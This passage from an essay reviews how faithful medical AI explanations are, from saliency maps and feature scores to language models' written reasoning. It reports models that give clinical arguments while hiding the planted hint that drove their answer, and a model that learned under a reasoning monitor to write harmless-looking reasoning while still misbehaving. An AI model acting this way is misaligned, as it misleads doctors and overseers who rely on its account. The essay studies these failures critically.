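The sum runs over every set T of the other variables, |T| is the number of variables in the set, and v is the model's prediction given only those variables. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, so software usually takes shortcuts or samples the subsets. Most models also need a value in every field, so the software has to replace the variables left out of a set. It commonly uses values from a background group of patients, and the choice of group affects the result. An age of 71 may raise a risk score compared with a background of 40-year-olds and lower it compared with a background of 85-year-olds.

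LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from 2016, fits a simple model around one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, and looks for a weighted sum that imitates the results, paying most attention to copies close to the original. For a film, it divides the image into patches and blanks out random combinations of them. If z marks which features remain in a copy, f is the black box and g the weighted sum, LIME minimises:

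error = Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The four risks above can serve as the altered copies. If all four count equally, the best weighted sum gives A 17 points and B 13, the same as SHAP. If the copies with one factor count twice as much as the copy with neither, and the copy with both counts four times as much, A gets 19.3 and B 15.3. The patient and the black box are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because of the closeness setting, which a programmer chose.

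### Scrambled networks and radiologists' outlines

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that any heat map, or "saliency map", should pass. The researchers replaced the learned weights in trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps as they went. If a map explains what a network has learned, this should degrade it severely. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM that incorporates it did not change at all, however many layers the researchers randomised. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave most of a handwritten digit positive relevance.

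Integrated gradients had a subtler problem. The values behind the map stopped corresponding to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the photograph was still recognizable in the map. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation, arguing that the test's outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and produced a visibly different map for a network with random weights. A method may therefore fail the original test partly because of the images used. Passing is also limited evidence that a method is reliable, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still mislead.

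In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with human experts on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the study. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team suspected the maps performed poorly because they were stretched to the size of the X-rays. The maps had 14 × 14 cells and the X-rays were typically 2000 × 2000 pixels, so each cell covered a square about 143 pixels wide.

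Maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested Grad-CAM maps on 520 findings from the same collection of outlined films. The hottest point of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches. Other radiologists, asked by the benchmark's makers to mark one representative point, hit the outline 88.8% of the time. DenseNet-121's rate varied widely; it was 96.4% for an enlarged heart at one hospital but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at another.

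Some results are much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a 2026 study, reports that the heat map's hottest point landed on the lesion in 91% of 912 CT images. Perhaps a tumour on a CT slice is easier to locate than a diffuse change on an X-ray.

All these comparisons test whether a map is plausible. If the network responded to a marker in the corner of the film, a faithful map would miss the radiologist's outline and score zero.

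### Whether a map can warn of a wrong answer

A hospital would get more use from a map that warned it when an output was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where their training data came from, and from hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. Each of their two networks made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about individual findings. Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the positive calls were false alarms, so there were plenty of errors to catch. For every map they calculated:

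enrichment = share of the map's colour that lies in the chest ÷ share of the film that the chest occupies

If the chest fills half the film and contains 80% of the colour, the enrichment is 1.6. DenseNet's maps typically had about this enrichment for both correct calls and false alarms. At the NIH, a randomly chosen correct call had a higher enrichment than a randomly chosen false alarm 48.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the cut-off, was higher for the correct call 64.6% of the time.

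In Hanoi, enrichment reached 61.8%, still below confidence at 68.5%. But a detector that combined the two, fitted on NIH films, did worse in Hanoi than one that used no map. At the NIH, concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer. The researchers suspect that much of this reversal came from the different mix of findings at each hospital. A hospital installing the product could not know in advance which association would hold there.

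Enrichment is a crude measure because it records only whether the colour is in the chest. A radiologist would also notice colour on the wrong lobe, but the study had no human readers. The result still weakens the reassurance often drawn from clinicians' plausibility ratings. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on another chest X-ray model, reports that clinicians gave the model's heat maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, but all 100 maps they rated came from X-rays the model had classified correctly. Without ratings for misclassified X-rays, it is unclear whether clinicians would find the maps any less plausible when the model is wrong.

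### Hiding the evidence

Testing faithfulness requires an experiment like the engineer's with the corner marker. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran one in *Attention Without Grounding* on language models that also accept images. Heat maps for these models usually show *attention*, the numbers that set how much each piece of the input feeds into a later calculation. The researchers greyed out each of 256 squares of a chest X-ray, one at a time, recorded how much the model's answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention map.

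A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. MedGemma-4B scored −0.10 and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, scored −0.12. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, scored +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any influence for a map to locate. On another collection of films, MedGemma scored +0.06. The safest reading is that attention in these models is only weakly related to which parts of the film matter, rather than that it points to the wrong parts.

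Another of the study's headline figures is that no language model's map had more than 22% of its colour inside the radiologists' outlines. This is weaker evidence than the hiding experiment, because the map from one of the two ordinary X-ray networks used as positive controls had only about 21% there.

Testing a heat map by hiding parts of the image has its own weakness, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) demonstrates on breast MRI. They removed patches in the order each of seven methods ranked them, highest first, and tracked how quickly the model's confidence fell. Lower scores mean a more faithful map. When they painted the patches black, HiResCAM scored 0.358, no better than the 0.355 for removing patches at random. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, leaving the rest of the scan unchanged, HiResCAM clearly beat random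 removal, scoring 0.417 against 0.512. Black squares probably make a scan so unlike the training images that confidence collapses whichever patches are covered. The model was weak (57% accuracy on 116 test cases), but the warning applies to any test that hides parts of an image. That includes Sadanandan and Behzadan's, although they also tried other fillings and none produced a positive correlation.

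### When the methods disagree

No single test settles which map to believe, so a careful user might run several methods and look for agreement. But the methods can disagree, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called the "disagreement problem" in 2022. Chapagai and colleagues recently found that, for DenseNet, the enrichment of Grad-CAM and SHAP maps correlated fairly closely across films (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME correlated only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45). For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed with each other but not with Grad-CAM.

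The methods can disagree without any of them having a bug, because they measure different things. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the film, LIME measures the effect of removing whole patches, and SHAP compares the film with other people's films. If the model has strong interactions between features, the results will differ. This is a problem because a product normally shows only one map, made with a method the vendor picked, under a label such as "why the AI flagged this".

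### Where, but not why

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that even a well-made heat map is inadequate for a doctor who has to decide about one patient. Suppose the map for the pneumonia score of 0.91 highlights the lower right lung. That region contains a dense shadow, but also two ribs, the edge of the diaphragm and perhaps a monitoring wire. The map shows that something there raised the score, but not what. The radiologist assumes it was the shadow, because that is what she would have used, and concludes that the network reasons as she does. Selvaraju and colleagues had acknowledged a similar limit in their own method, Grad-CAM, whose maps can easily locate the cat in a photograph without making clear why the network called it a tiger cat.

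I think the argument is right that a heat map can't show that an output is sound, but if the method is faithful, the map can still count against the output. A highlight over the lung is compatible with good and bad reasons, while one over the corner marker is hard to reconcile with any good reason. This may not help often. In Chapagai's study, about half or more of DenseNet's positive calls were wrong, but fewer than 3% of its positive calls had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be.

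Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection applies mainly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody knows whether the network recognised the kidney that the doctor sees in the highlighted area. Blood glucose and body mass index do have meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it is sensible for them to influence a prediction. This distinction is fair, and it makes feature scores more useful than heat maps, but the scores still don't fully explain why a model made its prediction. The score of 17 for factor A doesn't show that nearly half of A's effect depended on B.

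Boris Babic and colleagues made a broader criticism of explainable AI in *Science* in 2021. According to a summary in the trade publication HealthExec, they argue that explainable AI fits a second, simpler function to the outputs of a black box, while the black box still makes the predictions. The user gets a rationalisation and a false impression of understanding the system better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can change the explanation, and that a product built from several black boxes would need a chain of partial explanations.

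This describes LIME well, since LIME is such a second function, but it fits Grad-CAM less well. In a network like DenseNet, before the software removes the negative cells, the cells of the Grad-CAM map add up to the model's score, apart from a constant and a change of scale. They are therefore an accurate breakdown of the score, but a doctor can still gain ersatz understanding by reading that breakdown as an account of medical reasoning.

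### The defence of post hoc explanations

The philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) give the fullest reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They concede that post hoc explanations only approximate what the system does, can miss spurious patterns, and can encourage people to rely on the system too much. But they argue that an explanation can be worth having without replicating the system's reasoning.

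Human experts' explanations often don't match the process that produced their judgement, but patients and colleagues rely on them anyway. Some argue that it therefore seems unfair to demand more of software. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a colleague can ask a consultant what would have changed her mind and hold her to the answer in the next case, but can't do either with a heat map.

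Their next premise is that a representation can be literally false and still give understanding, as idealised models do in science. The relevant kind is *functional understanding*, the ability to predict how the output will change when the inputs change, and they cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved it. This is the strongest part of the defence, because it replaces a vague standard with one that researchers can test. But it also exposes the defence's weakness. A doctor looking at "A: 17, B: 13" will predict 23% where the model outputs 16%, and has no guide to when the scores mislead, whereas physicists know roughly where an idealised gas stops behaving like a real one.

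Supporters of heat maps also point to their effect on clinicians' accuracy. In a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the AI's output. If other experiments with clinicians find a similar benefit, that is a reason to show the maps even if they don't accurately reflect how the AI reached its output, but it would not be evidence that the maps explain that output.

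Hatherley and colleagues accept that explaining an output doesn't show that the output is true. They say an explanation can become part of a justification when a clinician combines it with "institutional explanations" of who built the system, what data it was built on, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. But the institutional explanations then provide most of the justification. The evidence from the three hospital sites suggests that a doctor who already knows the model's error rate and its confidence in the case gains almost nothing from seeing which areas the heat map highlights.

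Their last premise is that the risks are manageable. They point out that human explanations also carry bias and cause overconfidence, and that designers can make users wait thirty seconds, commit to their own judgement first, or look at several explanations instead of one. These measures may well reduce uncritical acceptance, but they can't make an unfaithful map faithful. A doctor who sees three conflicting maps learns to be cautious but still doesn't know which one to believe.

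### Auditing a model and justifying a result

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a University of Toronto account of a talk Ghassemi gave in 2020, she thinks explanations can and should help people audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. She objects to using them to reassure a doctor about one patient, a narrower position than the phrase "false hope" suggests.

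Heat maps, like the tools for taking a network apart, are more useful to an auditor than to a doctor. An auditor can look for patterns across many films, such as a corner that is repeatedly highlighted on images from one machine. Errors in individual maps then matter less, provided they don't all lean the same way. She can also treat a map as a hunch and test it. If the hunch is wrong, she loses an afternoon, whereas a doctor misled by a single map may harm a patient. Auditors have caught shortcuts this way, and Cinà and colleagues add that developers could drop a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

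Hatherley and colleagues cite later work by Adebayo's group, which found that explanations used in an audit may fail to reveal a spurious pattern that nobody already suspects. Monitoring software could detect a shift in a model's heat maps and prompt a hospital to recheck its error rates, but the shift wouldn't show whether those rates had got worse. When Chapagai and colleagues moved DenseNet to Stanford data, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings, while the vision transformer's maps became more concentrated there overall.

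I would keep two modest clinical uses for heat maps and feature scores. A heat map can prompt a radiologist to look again at part of a film, as long as she judges that area for herself. Feature scores can expose bad data. For example, if an adult's risk score depends mostly on a body weight of 7 kg, someone has left out a digit. In both cases the doctor checks the patient or the record directly, so the explanation doesn't need to be faithful. There is no such check when someone writes in the chart that the AI's diagnosis is sound because the heat map highlighted the right area.

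## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A heat map requires a separate program, but a language model will explain its own answer whenever a doctor asks, and the explanation usually reads like a competent case presentation. Developers of medical AI often rely on these explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought by how much they depended on the written reasoning, and manually checked the medical papers further. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or the safety argument would fail if the written reasoning didn't match the model's computation.

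An LLM's written reasoning can influence its answer only if the reasoning comes first, because the model uses the text it has already written as input. An explanation it gives when a user later asks "why?" cannot have influenced the answer.

Even reasoning that a model writes before its answer may not contribute to that answer. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that is necessary to reach an answer from reasoning that a model merely tends to show. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the intermediate steps, much as most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. On an easy problem, it may write out steps only because its training favoured that style.

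### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Suppose an LLM reads the notes of a 71-year-old woman with suspected pneumonia and writes, "She is confused, is breathing 32 times a minute and is over 65, so she needs hospital treatment." According to Barez and colleagues, such a text must meet four conditions to count as a faithful explanation.

*Causal relevance* requires every step in the reasoning to affect the conclusion. If someone changed "she is confused" to "she is alert" and the model still recommended admission, that step was irrelevant. *Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasons. If the referral letter ended with "please admit" and those words determined the recommendation, the explanation fails this requirement, even though its description of the patient is accurate. *Completeness* requires the explanation to include every critical cause, though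 not every calculation. An explanation that left out a low oxygen reading would be incomplete if that reading had influenced the recommendation as much as the confusion had.

*Soundness* requires the steps to meet the normal standards of good reasoning. It fits less well with the other three conditions, because a model could reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede this, but still call all four conditions necessary. A faithful account of bad reasoning would be very useful to a doctor, who would then know to ignore the answer, so it makes more sense to treat soundness as a separate virtue.

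Testing the three causal conditions means changing the question or the reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

One way to test a model's explanation of its answer is to plant a cause for the answer and check whether the explanation includes it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with sample questions whose right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often then picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the position in their reasoning, and instead gave reasons for whichever option they had picked.

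In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. In the cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to a summary of the study in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The explanations that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

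Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a derivation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. An attribution graph indicated that it had obtained the 0.8 by working backwards from the hint.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the position test, the models first saw three sample questions whose answer was always B. They then wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases, and their accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. Their explanations never mentioned position, but it had so little influence that there was nothing to mention. The weakness that Turpin's group found is therefore not a permanent feature of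 language models.

The result was very different in the hint test, where the researchers added a line naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B."

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

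The drop in accuracy is partly excusable, because the hint states the answer as a fact and developers train these models to go along with what a prompt tells them. It is harder to excuse GPT-5 and Gemini for giving a clinical argument for the wrong option without indicating where the option had come from. The researchers may have missed some subtle mentions, since they searched the explanations for set phrases and spot-checked the results by hand. The prompt also limited the reasoning to two to four sentences. Claude chose the hinted option equally often whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. A mention would therefore tell a doctor what might have influenced the answer, but not that the model had treated the hint with any caution.

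Real notes contain many hints. A referral letter may include the words "probably viral", and an old diagnosis may appear on every page of the record.

### Whether hint tests are too harsh

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model does many computations in parallel, and a few sentences can't describe them all. An explanation that leaves out the hint might still report other things that influenced the answer.

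One study took explanations that had failed a hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%, so the reasoning had influenced some of the answers even though it didn't mention the hint. The study also generated many explanations for each question and measured how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, this rate reached nearly 90% within 16 attempts for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. When the hint was in the question's metadata or was a visual mark, extra attempts hardly raised the rate.

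The result for repeated attempts is weak support for the explanation that a doctor actually reads. If a model mentions the hint with probability p each time, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1 and k = 16, the chance that at least one explanation mentions the hint is about 81%. The same model omits the hint from 90% of its explanations, and a doctor normally reads only one.

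Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But in these tests the hint is, by design, the factor that changed the answer, so an explanation that omits it is incomplete and leaves out the cause a doctor would most want to know. Most of the models Zaman and Srivastava tested were small, with three to eight billion parameters, although they report similar findings for larger ones.

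### Removing the clues an explanation cites

Other experiments test the reasons a model does give. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five steps of reasoning, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed, which happened for only 10–12% of steps.

One question in the study describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual bubbles inside his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. The model's explanation cited all four findings. When the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence of the question still included his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the hair and the blood cells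 would point to the same diagnosis. An unchanged answer would therefore be little evidence of whether the model had used the clue.

The test can be misleading. Suppose a model adds 2 points for each of three clues and diagnoses pneumonia at 3 points or more. A patient with all three clues scores 6. Removing any one clue leaves 4 points, so the diagnosis stands and none of the clues counts as causal, although the model used all three. A patient with only two of the clues scores 4. Removing either one leaves 2 points, so the diagnosis changes and both clues count as causal. The explanation "The diagnosis rests on these findings" is equally true for both patients, but it scores 0% for the first, whose diagnosis is clear, and 100% for the second, whose diagnosis is borderline.

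*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes the same criticism of Afolabi's experiment, that removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Removing clues in pairs would help. For the patient with 6 points, removing any two clues would change the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues list removal in pairs as future work and describe their 10% as a lower bound.

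They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and treat this as likely evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. But the two rates apply to very different numbers of questions, since GPT-5 had originally answered only 8 wrong and 92 right. On average, 31% of removals corrected its answer when it had been wrong, and 5% spoiled its answer when it had been right. That amounts to about 2.5 answers gained and 4.6 lost. Average accuracy therefore fell from 92% to 90%, which means the clues helped slightly.

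### The newborn with a heart defect

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 exam questions. Each model cited clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers removed these from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causally necessary, meaning that the answer changed when the concept was removed.

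The worked example is a question about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini had to choose what further tests would most likely find. It chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits the genetic condition DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts to explain its choice.

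| Concept cited | Answer after removal | Verdict of Bolla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual facial features | Unchanged | Not used |
| Heart abnormalities | Changed to a sign of bowel obstruction | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Not used |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Causal |

This gives a score of 3 out of 5, but the case as printed mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor the parathyroid glands. The syndrome is the model's own diagnosis, and the gland problem nearly restates the answer option, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed from the question. The score is 1 out of 3 if we count only the three facts about the mother and baby.

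Bolla and colleagues also go too far in calling the facial features a post hoc rationalisation. Their evidence is that the model gave the same answer without the small jaw and cleft palate, but a paediatrician might well suspect DiGeorge syndrome from the heart defect alone and still sincerely cite the palate as a supporting reason.

Explanations did worse in the study when the answer was correct. On average, 21.2% of cited concepts were necessary for correct answers, compared with 39.8% for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then produce a plausible rationale. Another possible explanation, illustrated by the invented pneumonia model, is that easy questions contain several clues to the same answer, so models get them right and no single clue is necessary. Wrong answers are less stable, and almost any change can alter them.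 The study also found that fewer concepts were necessary on easy questions and when a model gave the same answer on every run. Both explanations fit these findings, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The opposite error is also possible, because an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the missing clue. Bolla and colleagues reworded the newborn's case three times without altering its content, and one version led GPT-4o-mini to change its answer to a chromosome deletion. For three of the six models, such rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. The comparison is rough, because rewording alters the whole text and removing a concept alters only part of it, but it suggests that some concepts were labelled "causal" by chance.

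### Changing the facts of the case

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by looking at the reasoning as well as the answer. They changed a clinical detail in an exam question, such as the patient's age, the severity of the illness or the presence of a symptom, and checked whether the model's text reflected the change.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly picked acetazolamide when asked which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness. The researchers then replaced "acute" with "chronic", which is a different illness that affects people who have lived at high altitude for a long time. The model picked acetazolamide again. Its new reasoning described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness" and covered how to treat the acute form.

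Xu and colleagues call this *chain decoupling*: the reasoning doesn't mention the new detail and the answer doesn't change. It occurred in 72.9% of cases on average across 11 open models. Their other figures make it possible to fill in the remaining outcomes:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

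The unchanged answers were usually still acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither thought that the edit had clearly made a different answer correct. Acetazolamide, for example, may still be the best of the four drugs. The error is in the explanation, which should have reflected the change of illness. In some cases a missing detail is ambiguous, because a model could take account of it, reach the same answer, and leave it out of the explanation. That can't account for the mountain sickness example, where the explanation gives the wrong illness.

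In the 16.6%, the edit changed the answer but the reasoning never mentioned the edited detail. This result gets less attention but is stronger evidence against the explanations. The researchers had switched off random sampling for these models, so chance in the output can't explain the changes. The reasoning omitted the edited detail in about 85% of all changed answers, although two of the 11 models contributed roughly half of these cases. The two clinicians reviewed 75 edits that had changed an answer, and both judged the new answer harmful in 10. In one of these, changing the patient's demographic details led the model to classify an apparent case of sepsis as non-urgent.

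Xu and colleagues also altered the models' reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step, replacing a decisive word, inserting a neutral sentence or swapping the order of steps, then had the models continue from there. In 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. When nine of the open models were asked to answer without any reasoning, their median accuracy was 0.4 points higher than with it.

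Such results show that the models didn't need the written reasoning, but they may still have used it when it was available. The question was still in the prompt, so a model with a damaged chain could solve it again. Barez and colleagues describe the same redundancy inside models, where one route to an answer can take over when another is blocked. Xu and colleagues use "decorative" for reasoning that doesn't drive the answer, and they distinguish this from reasoning that misdescribes what drove the answer.

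### From exam questions to patients, and from old models to new ones

Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of reasoning that a model needs to write out, because a capable model can often answer them without doing so. They also list the right answer among four or five options and omit the irrelevant details of a real patient record. A model that had to reconcile three years of notes might depend far more on its written steps, or it might use many more hints that it doesn't mention. Jiang and colleagues say the field still lacks a faithfulness test for free-text reasoning over patients' records.

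Many of the models are also small or old. The 72.9% covers open models that mostly have 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from around 2024. Xu and colleagues also ran three commercial models but stored only their answers. Shuffling the options cut one of these models' accuracy (GPT-4o-mini) by 38.8 points, so Afolabi's reassuring result on position may not hold for older products still in use.

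Young's study covers a better range of recent systems, though its questions are not mainly medical. It tested 12 open reasoning models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The models mentioned hints least often when the hints appealed to consistency (35.5%) or invited them to defer to someone's opinion (53.9%). On a ward, the equivalents would probably be an earlier diagnosis in the notes and a senior colleague's hunch.

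Young also ran separate keyword searches on the private reasoning and the final answers. About 87.5% of the private reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. If a hospital's software shows doctors only the final answer, an auditor who reads the full reasoning will get a much better impression of the model than the doctors do. These percentages are imprecise, since three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

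### Attempts to make the explanations more faithful

Training a model to reason at length seems to help. Barez and colleagues cite work by James Chua and Owain Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. Chen's group found a rate of only 39% for R1, another sign that the rate depends on the test. Another team penalised inconsistent explanations during training, with only partial success. On complex problems, the models often reverted to plausible reasons that hadn't caused the answer.

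Training can also make a model's stated reasoning less reliable. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training when a monitor found suspicious content in its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Developers who rewarded a medical model for explanations that doctors liked would run a similar risk, because doctors can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

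A more reliable method is to have ordinary software, not the language model, carry out the final step. Young describes a system by Qing Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a short program, which the software then runs to get the answer. The program is therefore guaranteed to be a faithful explanation of that last step. For pneumonia, a model could extract the five CURB-65 items from the notes and leave the addition to a calculator. This wouldn't explain why the model read "muddled since yesterday" as confusion, but a doctor could check the five items against the notes in about a minute. The method works for scores, doses and eligibility rules, but not for most diagnoses, because nobody knows how to write them as programs.

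### Sources a doctor can check

A doctor can also check some of what a model writes without knowing how the model arrived at it. Zohny's *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* discusses AMIE, a Google research system that talks to patients and plans their care over several visits. AMIE shows its step-by-step reasoning and cites clinical guidelines. For a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that can cause dangerously high blood pressure, it cited a page of BMJ Best Practice and a guideline from NICE, which issues national guidance in England.

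Zohny accepts that AMIE's reasoning may partly be a justification composed after the fact, and suggests that its citations may therefore deserve more weight. Only an experiment on the model can confirm a statement such as "the model recommended this test because of her blood pressure." But a doctor can check the claim that "the guideline recommends this test for patients with these findings" by opening the public guideline, and can then decide whether her patient fits. If the guideline does recommend the test and the patient fits, the doctor has a good reason to order it, even if a stray word in the notes prompted the model's suggestion.

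Checking a cited guideline doesn't show that it influenced the model, so the check is of little use in predicting how the model will behave with the next patient. It also covers only what the model cited. A guideline may allow two treatments, and a model could recommend the cheaper one to patients with poor insurance while citing the guideline correctly every time. Massachusetts General Hospital warns of this kind of bias, in which each explanation looks clinically appropriate and the pattern shows up only across many patients. A citation also doesn't show what the model left out, so the doctor would have to know the guideline well enough to notice that the model had passed over an exception that applied to her patient.

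In a blinded study with simulated patients, 89–93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines, compared with 75–81% of those by primary care physicians. The result is impressive, as Zohny says, but it only measures the quality of the advice. He also notes that guidelines are fallible and don't cover every unusual case. Doctors would most want to know the model's reasons in those unusual cases.

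### Doctors' own explanations

Defenders of post hoc explanations compare them with the explanations human experts give, and the comparison applies to language models too. Zohny points out that much of doctors' judgement depends on tacit expertise and quick intuition, which they find hard to put into words. Psychologists also have evidence that people invent reasons in good faith. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. In Turpin's experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 similarly gave explanations that left out what had influenced their answers.

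We therefore can't require a faithful report of causes before acting on anyone's advice, but a model's explanation doesn't necessarily deserve as much trust as a doctor's. Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold models to a higher standard. First, users often take a chain of thought at face value, while other people can check a professional's account against records and qualifications. Second, developers can train a model, even by accident, so that its stated reasoning differs from its actual reasoning, and people don't normally undergo such training. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be impossible or unacceptable with a person.

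The last reason still depends mostly on future progress, because analysing a single answer from the inside takes so long. But a hospital can already run a simpler experiment. It can give a model the same notes with and without the phrase "probably viral" from the referral letter, several times each to allow for random sampling, and see whether the diagnosis changes. The same experiment is impossible with a consultant, who can't unread the phrase. Other clues may hide the effect of removing a single phrase, and the method tests only the influences that someone thinks to remove. Within those limits, it shows the doctor what affected the output without relying on the model's own account.

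## Whether explanations help clinicians judge an output

Clinicians on a shift can rarely test a model by removing a phrase and rerunning it, so they usually have only the displayed explanation to judge an output by. The practical case for showing explanations assumes that they lead clinicians to accept more correct outputs and reject more wrong ones. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the explanations are faithful. They give clinicians cases with known answers, supply AI advice that is sometimes wrong, show explanations to only some participants, and score the cases with correct advice separately from those with wrong advice.

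The scores have to be separate because an average can hide harm. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 patients with help from an AI that gets 80 of the diagnoses right.

| Doctors see | Correct when AI is right (80 patients) | Correct when AI is wrong (20 patients) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Output and explanation | 72 | 8 | 80 |

Overall accuracy rises from 76% to 80%. But when the AI is wrong, the doctors now diagnose only 8 of the 20 patients correctly, down from 12. The explanations have made the advice more persuasive without helping anyone judge it, and the average improves only because most of the advice was good. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, G the gain in accuracy on those cases and L the loss on the others, then:

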